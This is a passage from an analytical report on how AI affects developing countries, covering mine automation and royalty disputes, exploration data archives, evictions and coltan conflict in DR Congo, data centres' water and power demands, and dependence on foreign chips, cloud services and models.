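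Local governments near Yanacocha also received a lot of tax money from the mine, but Aragón and Rud found no sign that their extra spending raised household incomes. This matters for the invented mine because automation there moves money from wages to the government. Halving wages reduces the mine's local spending from $250 million to $210 million, or 16 percent. If incomes responded as they did in Peru, real incomes around the mine would fall by about 2.7 percent. One mine in Peru is a weak basis for predictions elsewhere, but the direction of the effect is plausible.

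Mines can also make people nearby poorer. Aragón and Rud (2016) found that farm productivity near gold mines in Ghana fell by almost 40 percent between 1997 and 2005, probably because of pollution. Kotsadam and Tolonen (2016) matched the opening and closing of nearly 200 African mines with surveys of 800,000 people. When a mine opened, men nearby moved from farming into skilled manual work, while women moved into services or stopped working. The gains faded when the mine closed. Driverless trucks most directly threaten the skilled manual jobs, and they don't reduce the pollution from processing ore. Mines also force some people off their land.

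### Renegotiation

In 1971 the economist Raymond Vernon gave the name "obsolescing bargain" to the pattern behind most disputes between mining companies and governments. Before construction, a company can invest elsewhere, so the government has to offer good terms. Once the mine is built, the company cannot move it. The company will keep the mine open as long as sales cover the running costs, even if it never recovers the cost of construction.

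The hypothetical mine has $450 million a year left after running costs of $550 million, and the government receives $165.6 million of that. In theory, the government could take nearly all of the $450 million before the owners would do better by closing the mine, but the owners would stop replacing equipment long before that, and other companies would hesitate to invest in the country.

Companies can also threaten to cut jobs. In January 2015 Zambia raised its royalty on open-pit mines from 6 to 20 percent. The companies warned of closures and thousands of job losses, and within months the government agreed to a 9 percent rate for all mines, according to *Zambia dumps mining royalty hike, settles at 9%* (2015).

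Mali has pushed harder, and its 2023 mining code raised the share that the state and local investors can take in new mines to as much as 35 percent. Resolute owned one of the most automated mines in Africa, but this did not protect it. In November 2024 the authorities detained its chief executive and two colleagues who had come to the capital for talks. The men went home after Resolute agreed to pay $160 million to settle its disputes with the state. The Canadian company Barrick refused similar demands for almost two years and lost control of its Malian gold mines to a court-appointed administrator before it settled in November 2025.

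Other governments have used ordinary law. S&P Global reports that in January 2026 Congo's government ordered mining companies to carry out a 2018 law that transfers 10 percent of their shares to Congolese citizens, on top of a 10 percent state share that cannot shrink. The government has promised employees interest-free loans to buy their part. Zimbabwe Now's *Govt Raises Gold Royalties to 10% as 2026 Budget Tightens Fiscal Discipline* describes a royalty that rises with the gold price. ZCCM-IH wants larger stakes in Zambian mines but says it will buy them on commercial terms. Resource disputes between investors and states reached a ten-year high in 2025, according to the law firm DLA Piper, which also blames competition over minerals between the United States and China.

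Automation could shift this balance in either direction. A company that employs few workers cannot threaten a government with thousands of layoffs, as the companies did in Zambia. But if the trucks depend on software run from Perth or California, the company could stop the mine from abroad, and soldiers who seized it might be unable to operate the trucks. Governments could reduce that risk by requiring local control rooms and a working copy of the software in the original contract, but that contract is negotiated before construction, when a poor country has the least bargaining power.

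### Who knows what is in the ground

AI could also improve a government's position before it signs a mining deal. Carroll and Caers (2026) make this case in *Artificial intelligence and the future of African mining*, a July 2026 report from the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. In the summary, they point out that Africa holds about a third of the world's critical mineral reserves but still depends on colonial-era surveys. They argue that AI could speed up discovery, reduce drilling time by up to 80 percent, make investment less risky and help governments model their policies. They want the United States to offer African countries "smart mining" partnerships that serve American security interests and bring those countries lasting benefits.

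The 80 percent is a projection from global data, not a result from African mines. Mining Indaba's *Artificial intelligence and the future of African mining* (2026), which includes part of the report, acknowledges that examples of AI in operations and processing are concentrated in more developed places. KoBold helped fund the task force behind the report and funds a Stanford research group that Caers founded. The Atlantic Council says donors have no control over its conclusions. But the basic argument does not depend on the funders, because a seller who knows what he is selling gets a better price.

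Suppose a government is selling the exploration licence for a block of land. The public data suggest a 10 percent chance of a deposit worth $1 billion after all costs, so bidders value the licence at about $100 million. One company has old drill logs showing the chance is 50 percent, which makes the licence worth $500 million. If only that company has the logs, it needs to bid only a little over $100 million. If the government publishes them before the sale, rivals will bid the price up towards $500 million. Having more companies able to read such data could also raise the price. Semafor's *Investors bet on AI mining to win Africa minerals scramble* reports that newer firms, such as Terra AI and the drilling company Durin, are building businesses around mining efficiency.

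In September 2025, Zambia opened a searchable online archive of exploration records going back to the 1920s. Congo cannot do the same with many of its records because they are in Belgium. DW's *Belgian museum and US firm in fight over Congo minerals data* (2026) describes millions of fragile documents on nearly 500 metres of shelves at the AfricaMuseum near Brussels. Congo asked for the archives in the 1960s and Belgium refused, according to Restitution Matters' *Belgian museum caught in row over millions of DR Congo colonial records*. In 2025, KoBold signed an agreement with the Congolese government to digitise the archives, but the museum has not let the company in.

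The museum's director, Bart Ouvry, told AFP that handing a whole archive to a company that might have commercial interests would be unethical (Manchester Times, *Belgian museum blocks US firm's access to DRC mining files*). KoBold's director in Congo, Benjamin Katabuka, says the company would put the scans online immediately, BusinessWorld reports. If it did, rivals would see the same records, but KoBold already has the software and exploration team to act on them first. The museum plans to do the scanning itself. Until it finishes, Belgium, the former colonial power, still decides how soon Congo can read its own geological records. Congo has meanwhile hired another company, Xcalibur Smart Mapping, to do a new geological survey, according to iAfrica.

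According to Business Wire, Burundi, one of the poorest countries in the world, signed an agreement with KoBold to digitise its geological data in March 2026, at an event in Washington hosted by the US State Department. At the same event, the metals company Lifezone agreed with the government on exclusive rights to evaluate Musongati, the country's most important nickel deposit. Burundi's mining minister, Hassan Kibeya, told S&P Global that he wants complete transparency and that the country still lacks basic surveys. Finance in Africa's *Burundi's $350m nickel push lifts Lifezone, but execution and data risks loom* raised doubts about who would control the data.

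Mishra (2026) reported on 4 December 2026, in *Lifezone and KoBold agree to explore Musongati project in Burundi*, that the two companies would form a joint venture for the deposit. Geologists have known about Musongati since the 1970s, so KoBold did not need Burundi's archive to find it. The conflict of interest concerns undiscovered deposits, because the company organising Burundi's records may also want to bid for licences there. The government could remove most of the company's advantage by publishing every record before it sells any licences.

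## Land, evictions and conflict around minerals and data centres

Even when a government negotiates a larger share of a mine's income, the families living on top of the ore still have to move. AI can add to this displacement by raising demand for metal, which makes more deposits profitable to mine. Data centres can also harm people nearby directly by taking land, water or electricity. It is hard to estimate how many of the people who have lost homes or land would have kept them without AI.

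### The metals in AI hardware

A data centre is a building full of computers, with the cables, cooling equipment and backup power that keep them running. Copper carries the electricity. Small components called capacitors keep the voltage steady, and many of them contain tantalum, a metal from an ore called coltan. Some power and optical chips contain gallium. The magnets that turn hard drives and fans contain rare earths, and some backup batteries contain cobalt.

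DR Congo mined about 1,300 of the world's 2,500 tonnes of tantalum in 2025, according to Friedline (2026), in *Tantalum*, a summary for the US Geological Survey. China refines most of the supply of nearly all these metals, including 95 percent of gallium, according to the IEA's *Energy and AI* (2025).

| Metal | Mostly mined in | Mostly refined in | Data centres' demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | Chile, DR Congo, Peru | China | 1–4% of world demand |
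| Tantalum | DR Congo, Rwanda, Nigeria | China, Kazakhstan, Germany, United States | Unknown, growing fast |
| Cobalt | DR Congo | China | Unknown, probably very small |
| Gallium | China, as a by-product | China | Up to 10% of today's supply by 2030 |
| Rare earths | China, Myanmar, Australia, United States | China | Growth by 2030 equal to 3% of 2024 demand |

The rare earths figure is an IEA estimate, quoted in The Oregon Group's *AI data centers to drive 2% of global copper demand by 2030*. AI matters most for gallium, but producers recover gallium mainly while processing aluminium and zinc ores, so extra demand for it opens few new mines.

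Copper has the best data. S&P Global's *Copper in the Age of AI* (2026) estimates that data centres used 1.1 million of the 28.4 million tonnes the world consumed in 2025, or 4 percent. That figure includes copper for ordinary cloud computing, cryptocurrency and a share of the power lines and wind and solar plants that supply data centres. Data centres built for training AI used about 0.3 million tonnes, or 1 percent. Electric cars used 2.7 million tonnes, power grids 4.3 million and construction 7.5 million. Google supported the study, as did mining companies, which benefit when investors expect a shortage. Other forecasts are lower. BloombergNEF expects data centres to use about 0.4 million tonnes a year over the next decade, according to *AI data centers to worsen copper shortage*.

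AI accounts for a larger share of the growth in copper demand than of total demand. S&P Global expects copper demand to rise by 13.9 million tonnes between 2025 and 2040. Data centres would account for 1.4 million tonnes of that increase, or 10 percent, compared with 3.7 million for electric cars and 2.8 million for grids.

### Evictions around Kolwezi

Kolwezi, a city in southern DR Congo, sits on some of the world's richest copper and cobalt ore. *Powering Change or Business as Usual?*, a 2023 Amnesty International report, documents forced evictions at four industrial mines there. Amnesty and IBGDH, a Congolese organisation, interviewed more than 130 people in Kolwezi for the report.

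One mine borders a crowded neighbourhood called Cité Gécamines. A company controlled by China's Zijin Mining reopened the open pit in 2015, and hundreds of residents have since had to leave. They received compensation, but former residents said it was too little to buy a comparable house. Some had moved from a home with running water and electricity to one without either.

Chemaf, a Congolese company, acquired a concession near the city that included Mukumbi, a settlement of about 400 buildings. In 2015 its representatives told the local chief that residents should leave. In November 2016 soldiers of the presidential guard burned the settlement down, including its school and health centre, without giving residents time to move, and beat people who resisted. After protests, Chemaf agreed in 2019 to pay $1.5 million through the local authorities, or about $3,750 per building, but some families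 received as little as $300. Chemaf denies wrongdoing.

At a third mine, owned by the Eurasian Resources Group, soldiers stood guard in 2020 as bulldozers flattened the fields of 21 farmers. The fourth is Kamoa-Kakula, which Zijin runs with the Canadian company Ivanhoe.

Amnesty blames the expansion of these mines on demand for rechargeable batteries, above all for electric cars. Most of the evictions it describes happened before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. But AI now uses some of the copper. By S&P Global's estimates, a 100-megawatt data centre for training AI contains about 3,900 tonnes of copper, as much as the mine beside Cité Gécamines produces in eleven days.

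### Coltan from Rubaya

The hills around Rubaya, in eastern DR Congo, supply about 15 percent of the world's tantalum. Miners there dig coltan, the ore that contains it, by hand. The M23 rebels, who UN investigators say fight alongside Rwandan troops, tightened their hold on the surrounding roads in late 2023 and took the mines in April 2024. Rwanda denies backing M23 and describes its military measures as defence against a hostile militia.

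*Who Buys Rwanda's Smuggled Coltan?* (allAfrica, 2026) reports a Global Witness investigation that traced coltan ore smuggled out of the Democratic Republic of Congo. Motorbikes and cars carry the ore into Rwanda through checkpoints run by M23 rebels, where traders must prove they have paid the group's taxes. Exporters in Rwanda mix it with Rwandan ore and often ship it with papers from a tracing scheme that label it Rwandan. Smelters in China and Kazakhstan turn it into tantalum for capacitors. Global Witness says the metal may have reached Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon without their knowledge. It also names carmakers and phone companies, and the investigation doesn't show how much of the metal ends up in AI servers.

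UN experts estimate that smugglers take more than 120 tonnes of coltan a month from Rubaya to Rwanda. If the ore is about 26 percent tantalum, as the US Geological Survey assumes for such concentrates, it would contain some 375 tonnes of tantalum a year. The Survey puts Rwanda's 2025 mine production at 400 tonnes, so much of Rwanda's recorded output may come from Congo.

The experts also found that M23 collected at least $800,000 a month in taxes on the coltan, according to allAfrica. At the average price in 2024, 120 tonnes of coltan contained about $6.4 million worth of tantalum oxide, so the rebels took roughly an eighth. Miners, traders and exporters shared the rest, and Rwanda gained trade and tax revenue. *Violence for Sale* (Behalal, 2026), a report by the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, describes the coltan as Rwanda's de facto reward for its part in the war.

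Amnesty International documented the killing of 18 miners at Rubaya and at Lomera, a gold site further south (*M23 Fighters Abused Miners and Trafficked Gold and Coltan to Rwanda*, allAfrica, 2026). M23 fighters forced other miners to work underground for more than a week at a time. Amnesty interviewed only 26 people, because M23 controls access to the mines. On 28 January 2026, a landslide and mine collapse at Rubaya killed more than 200 people, according to Argus (2026).

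M23's wider advance has driven hundreds of thousands of people from their homes. The group has also set up its own courts, taxes and administration, and the UN's *Midterm report of the Group of Experts* (2025) concluded that it wants to govern an autonomous region in the long term. If it succeeds and stays in power only with Rwanda's help, that would be subjugation in the sense defined earlier. The rebels and their backers have advanced using conventional troops, supported by drones and signal jamming.

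AI demand is unlikely to explain why M23 took Rubaya. Tantalum ore cost less on average in 2024 than in 2022 or 2023, and eastern DR Congo had already been at war for most of three decades. But AI may now be making the mines more valuable to whoever holds them. Silvana Fehling, who heads the tantalum industry's association, says in Argus' *Growth and challenges for the Ta, Nb industry* (2026) that AI is a big driver of demand because data centres need huge numbers of reliable capacitors.

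The price of tantalum oxide rose from about $100 a pound at the end of 2025 to $280 in late March 2026. Analysts writing for MMTA, a trade association for minor metals, attribute the rise to the interruption at Rubaya, Chinese stockpiling, low inventories at Chinese refineries, and growing demand from AI and electric cars. Nobody has separated out AI's share of the rise. If Rubaya's mines returned to normal output at the March price and M23 still took an eighth, M23 would collect about $3 million a month instead of $800,000.

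### The US minerals agreement

In June 2025 the United States brokered a peace agreement in which DR Congo and Rwanda promised to stop fighting and to stop supporting armed groups. It also envisaged developing the region's mineral trade jointly. The two presidents reaffirmed the deal in Washington on 4 December 2025, and DR Congo signed a separate partnership agreement with the United States the same day.

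Under that agreement, DR Congo draws up a list of mineral deposits and unlicensed exploration areas called the Strategic Asset Reserve. Companies from the United States and countries aligned with it get the first chance to make an offer for them. A joint committee oversees the arrangement. DR Congo also promised tax and legal reforms to attract investors, and agreed to send more of its metal west by rail to the Angolan port of Lobito. In return, the United States promised to encourage investment and deepen cooperation on security, but it did not commit to defending DR Congo.

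Supporters of the agreement say it could bring in companies that face stricter scrutiny than smugglers do, and give Washington a reason to restrain Rwanda. Critics object that DR Congo narrowed its choice of buyers while Rwandan troops were on its territory, which weakened its bargaining position. Congolese lawyers challenged the agreement in the Constitutional Court in January 2026. Each mine's terms, including royalties and the state's shares, still depend on its contract.

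The fighting continued. M23 seized the city of Uvira within days of the ceremony, then withdrew (United Nations, 2026). In July 2026 UN experts found that all parties were violating the peace terms (Mcmakin, 2026). The earliest commercial interest was in the south, away from the war. In February 2026 the Swiss company Glencore announced a preliminary agreement to sell 40 percent of two copper and cobalt mines in the Kolwezi area to a consortium backed by the US government.

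American investors have also shown interest in Rubaya. Amnesty International has asked the United States and European governments not to make any agreement on mines that M23 controls until independent monitors have full access. Analysts at MMTA doubt that outside companies can develop Rubaya before there is peace, and say the miners already working there would have to consent.

### Mineral prices and violence

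Rubaya is only one case, and its war has many causes. In *This Mine Is Mine!* (2017), the economists Nicolas Berman, Mathieu Couttenier, Dominic Rohner and Mathias Thoenig examined the whole of Africa from 1997 to 2010. They divided the continent into squares about 55 kilometres wide and recorded which squares had industrial mines and where violence occurred. Comparing mining areas with other areas would mislead, because violence can scare away mining companies, and a weak state can attract both mines and rebels. The economists therefore used changes in world prices, which fighting near a single mine hardly affects. They estimated an equation of this form:

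conflict in a square (1 or 0) = square constant + constant for each country and year + γ × (1 if the square has a mine, 0 if not) × log of the world price of its mineral + error

The constants work as in Donaldson's study of Indian railways, except that each country has a separate constant for each year. The main version leaves out squares where mines opened or closed, so that γ measures only the effect of price.

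Their estimate of γ is about 0.07. Doubling a mineral's price raises its logarithm by 0.69, so the chance of violence in a mining square in a given year goes up by about 5 percentage points. They calculated that the rise in mineral prices over the period could explain up to a quarter of the average level of violence in African countries. They also found that when an armed group won control of a mining area, it then fought more elsewhere, which suggests that money from the mines funded the fighting.

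A study by the economist Raúl Sánchez de la Sierra (2020) found that when demand from electronics makers sent the coltan price soaring in 2000, armed groups in eastern DR Congo settled at coltan mines, protected them and taxed the output. Coltan is easy to tax at the mine because it is bulky and hard to hide. Gold is easy to hide, so when its price rose, armed groups instead settled in the villages where miners spent their earnings.

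The political scientist Darin Christensen (2019), however, found that commercial mining in Africa more than doubled the chance of a protest or riot nearby but did not increase rebel activity. Berman and his colleagues also had data only on industrial mines, so their estimate may not apply to coltan dug by hand.

If each extra 1 percent of copper demand raises the price by 2 percent until new mines open, data centres, at 4 percent of demand, would raise it by about 8 percent. Based on their result, the chance of violence in a copper-mining square would then rise by 0.07 × log(1.08), or about half a percentage point. Data centres built to train AI would alone raise it by about 0.15 points. The effect could be much larger for tantalum, because the market is small and an armed group already controls a big part of the supply.

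### Data centres and their neighbours

Data centres displace far fewer people than mines do. A large one covers tens of hectares, and the developer can usually choose among many sites. Most disputes over data centres are about water and electricity.

Johor, the Malaysian state opposite Singapore, had about 10 megawatts of data centres in 2021. Singapore had paused construction of new data centres to save power, and developers moved across the strait, often to former oil-palm plantations that owners were willing to sell. By 2025 Malaysia's main electricity company had contracts to supply data centres with almost 6 gigawatts, though they were using only a small fraction of that. Peak demand on the Malay peninsula was about 20 gigawatts. Officials said 101 data centres had applied for 808 million litres of water a day, whereas Johor and two other states could provide 142 million. Johor turned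 down nearly a third of applications in 2024, and in November 2025 it stopped approving the types of data centre that use the most water. In early 2026, residents near one construction site protested about dust.

Cooling a data centre by evaporation uses a lot of water and relatively little electricity. Operators can reduce their water use with a closed circuit, which reuses the same water but usually needs more electricity to get rid of the heat.

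The Anacé, an Indigenous people in north-eastern Brazil, say that the data centre being built for TikTok at Caucaia is on their traditional land and that nobody consulted them properly. Federal prosecutors have questioned the simplified procedure the state used to license it. The dispute is not about an eviction but about the Anacé's claim to land that is not officially recognised as theirs. The data centre is designed to use a closed cooling circuit, and its licence allows for about 30,000 litres of water a day, roughly what 200 people use at home. It is designed for around 200 megawatts of computers, which would use as much electricity as some 850,000 Brazilian homes if they ran constantly. The developer plans to supply it from new wind farms.

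Microsoft, Google and Amazon have put data centres in Querétaro, a dry state north of Mexico City. Most of the state was in drought in early 2024, and activists accuse its government of favouring the companies over households. People in Las Cenizas, a village near a Microsoft site, told the New York Times in 2025 that power cuts and water shortages had become longer and more frequent since the data centre opened. Microsoft said it had investigated and found no sign that it was responsible. Rural Mexico had outages before the data centres arrived, and nobody has published the local grid data that could show whether they made the outages worse.

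### Jobs, taxes and power bills

The main local benefits of data centres are construction work, a few permanent jobs, taxes and payments for power. In 2025 Johor counted 42 approved projects worth about $43 billion, which it expected to create about 6,000 jobs. That is about $7 million per job, because most of the money pays for imported chips and other equipment. Governments often give up some of the tax. Caucaia's data centre is in an export zone with large tax exemptions, and Malaysia offers tax breaks to operators.

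The price a data centre pays for electricity may matter more than the jobs it creates. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts all year uses 876 million kilowatt-hours. If the local utility earns one cent more on each than it costs to supply, it gains $8.8 million a year. If it loses one cent on each, other customers or taxpayers lose the same amount. By comparison, a staff of 150 earning $20,000 each would bring in $3 million a year. Malaysia raised its tariff for data centres in 2025 partly to protect other customers.

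The question is more pressing in Africa. According to S&P Global, the average person in sub-Saharan Africa used 386 kilowatt-hours of electricity in 2022, compared with 12,551 in the United States. A 100-megawatt data centre would use as much electricity as 2.3 million people at the sub-Saharan average. In 2024 Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 announced a data centre in Kenya that would run on geothermal power and could eventually reach a gigawatt, more than 40 percent of the country's peak demand.

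Because public grids are unreliable, many data centres in Africa arrange their own supply. Several in Lagos generate power from gas. In South Africa, Teraco is building a 120-megawatt solar plant and will send the power to its data centres over the public grid. Supporters say that private plants spare the grid a heavy load and bring in investment that the state cannot afford. Opponents say that these plants take gas, good sites and engineers that could serve homes, and that public utilities lose the large customers whose bills help pay for rural lines. Requiring data centres to build more capacity than they need and sell the surplus to the grid would meet part of this objection, but only if the utility can pay for the power and has lines to carry it. African governments also have to decide whether computing capacity controlled by foreign companies is worth the power it uses.

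### Which harms would exist without AI

Most of the displacement around mines would have happened without AI. The pit at Cité Gécamines reopened seven years before ChatGPT was released. If all data centres disappeared, copper demand would fall by about 4 percent and mining companies would drop their most expensive projects. Kolwezi's ore is so rich that its mines would be among the last to close. M23 would still be fighting in eastern DR Congo and taxing coltan, though the coltan would probably sell for less.

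AI has contributed much more to the pressure on water and power in Johor and Querétaro. Both places were attracting data centres for ordinary cloud services before 2022, so some disputes would have arisen without AI, but the largest projects came with the AI boom. Protesters there are mostly trying to protect their water and electricity supplies or stop the dust, and few have lost their homes.

AI is likely to contribute more to displacement by mines in future. If displacement is proportional to the copper that new mines add, data centres would account for about one in ten people displaced by copper mining between now and 2040. Robots would add to that number if companies built hundreds of millions of them, because each needs copper wiring too.

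## Dependence on foreign chips, cloud services and models

DR Congo exports metal that ends up in AI servers and imports most of the AI services its people use. Economists have argued since the 1940s about whether this kind of trade keeps a country poor. Classical economists expected it to favour sellers of raw materials because land and minerals are in limited supply, as *Terms of Trade Shocks and Economic Performance 1870-1940* explains. Around 1950 the Argentine economist Raúl Prebisch and the German-born economist Hans Singer, who both worked for the United Nations, argued that it put those sellers at a disadvantage.

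### Dependency theory

Prebisch estimated from British trade figures that a given quantity of raw materials bought about a third fewer manufactured goods in the late 1930s than in the late 1870s. He and Singer gave two reasons. First, as people get richer, they spend a smaller share of their income on food and raw materials. Second, when factories in rich countries became more productive, organised workers took much of the gain as higher wages. In poor countries somebody was always willing to work for less, so productivity gains in mines and plantations went to foreign buyers as lower prices.

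The evidence for falling prices is mixed. British import prices included freight, which got much cheaper, so part of the apparent fall was in shipping costs. *Prebisch-Singer Hypothesis* reports that the economist Charles Kindleberger found in the 1950s no conclusive decline for raw materials as such, but some decline for the countries that sold them. Later work finds a stronger trend for crops such as cocoa than for metals such as copper. Many governments nevertheless tried to replace imports with their own manufactures. They still had to import the machines for the new factories, and many ran short of foreign currency.

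In *Dependency and Development in Latin America* (1969), the sociologists Fernando Henrique Cardoso, later president of Brazil, and Enzo Faletto argued that foreign companies needed local partners in dependent countries. Landowners, merchants and officials benefited from the arrangement and defended it politically. They also thought a dependent country could industrialise. Brazil, for example, was getting car factories, but foreign companies owned them, the designs came from abroad, and most of the cars went to a fairly small middle class.

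South Korea and Taiwan are the main counterexamples to the claim that dependence keeps poor countries poor. Around 1960 both were poor and relied on the United States for aid, military protection and a large export market, and within two generations both were rich. Dependency theorists reply that the United States gave them unusually generous terms because of the Cold War. The South Korean government also steered cheap credit to exporters and for years preferred licensing foreign technology to letting foreigners own its factories. Poor countries can therefore rely on a rich one and still become rich, but it probably matters whether local firms learn to use and improve what they import.

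### The theory applied to AI

Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, argue that poorer countries have to adopt AI designed for conditions very different from their own, and call this "a contemporary form of technological colonialism". Their main concern is who owns the technology and writes its rules. Prebisch's claim about prices has so far fitted AI badly. In 2023 OpenAI charged $30 for a million tokens (fragments of words) of input to its GPT-4 model. Two years later, models at least as good cost under $1 for the same amount, so a tonne of copper now buys far more AI than it did then.

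Cardoso and Faletto's point about local partners fits better. The World Bank's *World Development Report* describes a case in which, according to investigators, Indonesian officials rigged the tender for a temporary national data centre in return for kickbacks and cost the state an estimated 140.8 billion rupiah (more than $8 million). The courts could punish that, but they cannot punish a legal concession for being unwise, such as a tax holiday that outlasts several governments.

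Dependence differs a good deal between the layers of the AI stack:

| Layer | Who controls most of it | How a supplier could squeeze a buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Minerals | China for refining; many countries for mining | Export licences for refined metal |
| Chips | American designers, a Taiwanese manufacturer, Dutch machines | Export bans, quotas, high prices |
| Data centres | Mainly American and Chinese companies | No replacement chips, no expansion |
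| Cloud services | Amazon, Microsoft and Google; Alibaba and Huawei | Suspended accounts, dollar prices, costly exits |
| Data | Large platforms and some governments | Refusal to share it |
| Models | American companies for the strongest; Chinese ones for many open-weight models | Withdrawn access, higher prices |
| Applications | Many firms, including local ones | Removal from Apple's or Google's app store |

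### Chips and cloud services

Chips are harder to replace than cloud services or models. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the processors that train AI, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan with machines from ASML. The United States claims authority over chips made abroad with American technology, so it can block sales almost anywhere by refusing a licence. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped most countries, including India, Brazil and Kenya, at roughly 50,000 advanced processors through 2027, with exceptions for approved companies. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May, before it took effect.

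A rule of 15 November 2026 deals with Chinese firms that rent American chips in other countries. BIS (2026), the American agency that runs export controls, said the rule would bring remote access into line with the limits on shipping the chips themselves. According to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026), the rule restricts sales to third-party data centres in countries under an American arms embargo and requires licences for five more countries. Sudan, Haiti and DR Congo have all been on the embargo list, so although the rule is aimed at Chinese firms, a company planning a data centre in Kinshasa may now need American approval.

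The World Bank applies Vernon's obsolescing bargain to data centres too. But a government has less leverage over a data centre's owner than over a mining company, because ore keeps its value in the ground, while chips are out of date within a few years and the owner decides whether to replace them.

Cloud companies can cut off a customer within hours. In July 2025 the European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft. Microsoft then suspended the refiner's e-mail and other services, although India had not sanctioned the company. Nayara went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services about a week after stopping them.

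Price rises can hurt customers even when they have no dispute with their provider. Providers usually charge in dollars, and the Nigerian naira fell from about 460 to the dollar in mid-2023 to about 1,500 at the end of 2024, so a $100 monthly bill rose from about 46,000 naira to about 150,000. A provider can also raise its price because switching is expensive. Suppose a hospital group pays $1 million a year, a rival would charge $1.1 million, and switching would cost $600,000 in rewritten software and new tests. Over three years, the rival's fees and the switch would total $3.9 million, so the current provider could charge up to $1.3 million a year before the hospitals would save money by leaving. If the software were built to work with any model and switching cost only $60,000, the limit would be $1.12 million.

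### Eighteen days without two models

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreigners' access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models (Reuters, 2026). A letter published by the office of US Representative Liccardo (2026) describes the measure as a worldwide licence requirement.

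Anthropic could not tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the two models off for everybody. The government allowed some vetted users to access Mythos 5 from 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) calls the episode the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier models.

A Kenyan clinic or Brazilian software firm that used Fable 5 lost access to it because of a dispute about Chinese and Russian spies. The order also cut off Americans. The practical damage was probably limited, because the order named only two models and customers could return to older ones or switch to a competitor. But a government whose tax office relied on one of these models would have had no warning and no standing to object.

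### Chinese controls on metals and AI

China's power over mineral supplies comes from refining. It restricted exports of some rare earths in April 2025 and widened the controls that October. Mayer Brown's *PRC Announces New Export Controls on Rare Earth and Battery Materials* (2025) explains that, for certain items, the new rules also covered goods made outside China with Chinese materials or technology. China suspended the October rules after Xi Jinping and Donald Trump reached a deal, but has extended the suspension only until January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). It has also paused restrictions on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States until 27 January but still bans sales to the American military, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic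 metals* (2026). These short extensions let the United States plan only a few months ahead, and smaller buyers have no such deal.

China also proposed export controls on AI on 16 October 2026. The draft covers 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters. It would forbid exports of core technology from large models trained on sensitive national data, and of agents that serve defence, government or critical infrastructure, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that technology companies have already released openly would be exempt, and that new open-source exports would get simplified licences. The public could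 comment until 15 November.

Within a week of the proposal, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). So the draft does not amount to a ban. But it puts the fewest restrictions on services that run on a Chinese company's servers, which China can switch off. Putting a controlled model on a foreign buyer's own servers, where Beijing could not easily withdraw it, would need permission.

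### Packages for allies and customers

The United States and China also compete to sell technology abroad. The American AI Exports Program, which began with an executive order in July 2025, promotes complete packages of American hardware, software and services to allies. China's Digital Silk Road has offered 5G networks, undersea cables, data centres and smart-city systems since 2015. The World Bank attributes this competition to the savings that come with scale and the chance for a country to make its own rules the world standard.

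A country's defence and trade ties can decide which side it takes on a technology, even if nobody threatens it. On genetically modified crops, governments closer to the European Union tended to ratify the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety early, while those closer to the United States ratified late or never joined. The World Bank sees a similar pattern in the Pax Silica Declaration, the founding document of an American initiative begun in 2025 to secure supply chains for the whole AI stack. The Bank lists 14 signatories, most of which rely on the United States for defence and trade far more than it relies on them. Only two, India and the Philippines, are developing countries. The correlation doesn't show that any government signed under pressure, since some probably wanted the investment.

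In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI system running on Huawei chips, a week after the US government had warned that using those chips anywhere could break American export rules. She withdrew the statement almost immediately.

### Why owning ore gives little leverage

The World Bank doubts that developing countries can trade ore for chips on good terms, even though they mine much of what the AI industry needs. Most cannot process their ore, and some deposits would never be profitable to mine. A country that stops selling ore mainly hurts the refiner, usually in China, while the chip designer in California may not notice for months. Data would also be hard to trade for chips, because in many poor countries it is scattered across agencies and dozens of languages.

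DR Congo, which mines about 70 percent of the world's cobalt, has tested this. It stopped cobalt exports in February 2025 and replaced the ban that October with quotas of 96,600 tonnes a year, less than half of what it produced in 2024. The price more than doubled. Selling a little under half as much at a little over twice the price brings in about the same money, and the country gains by keeping the rest in the ground to sell later. But the export limits did not give it better access to AI, and carmakers can switch to batteries without cobalt.

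Indonesia went further and banned exports of raw nickel ore in 2020 so that companies would smelt it there. By the government's figures, nickel exports rose from about $3 billion a year to more than $30 billion in 2022. Chinese companies now control about three-quarters of Indonesia's refining capacity. This resembles the growth Cardoso and Faletto described, in which foreigners own the local factories. It also suggests the World Bank is right that processing matters more than reserves, though Indonesia could insist on local processing only because it has so much of the world's nickel.

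### The cost of building everything at home

Some governments want AI sovereignty, meaning national ownership or control of the resources behind AI. Industry estimates put the cost of a gigawatt of AI data centres between $35 billion and $60 billion, so even a smaller centre of 100 megawatts would cost about as much as Rwanda's government spends in a year. Most of the money would go to foreign chip suppliers, and the government would have to pay much of it again when the chips wore out or became outdated. Countries that tried to replace imports with local manufacturing had a similar problem when their new factories needed foreign machines. The African Union's planned $60 billion AI fund would buy one or two gigawatts for the whole continent, if governments raised all of it and spent it only on data centres.

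The World Bank gives three reasons why such plans tend to disappoint. Local ownership doesn't end reliance on foreign hardware and software, and a cloud company's home government may still be able to demand data stored abroad. The state also takes on disputes over land, water and power, and unlike a private developer, it can't move the project to another country. Countries that build separately also lose economies of scale, which raises costs for all of them, especially the smallest.

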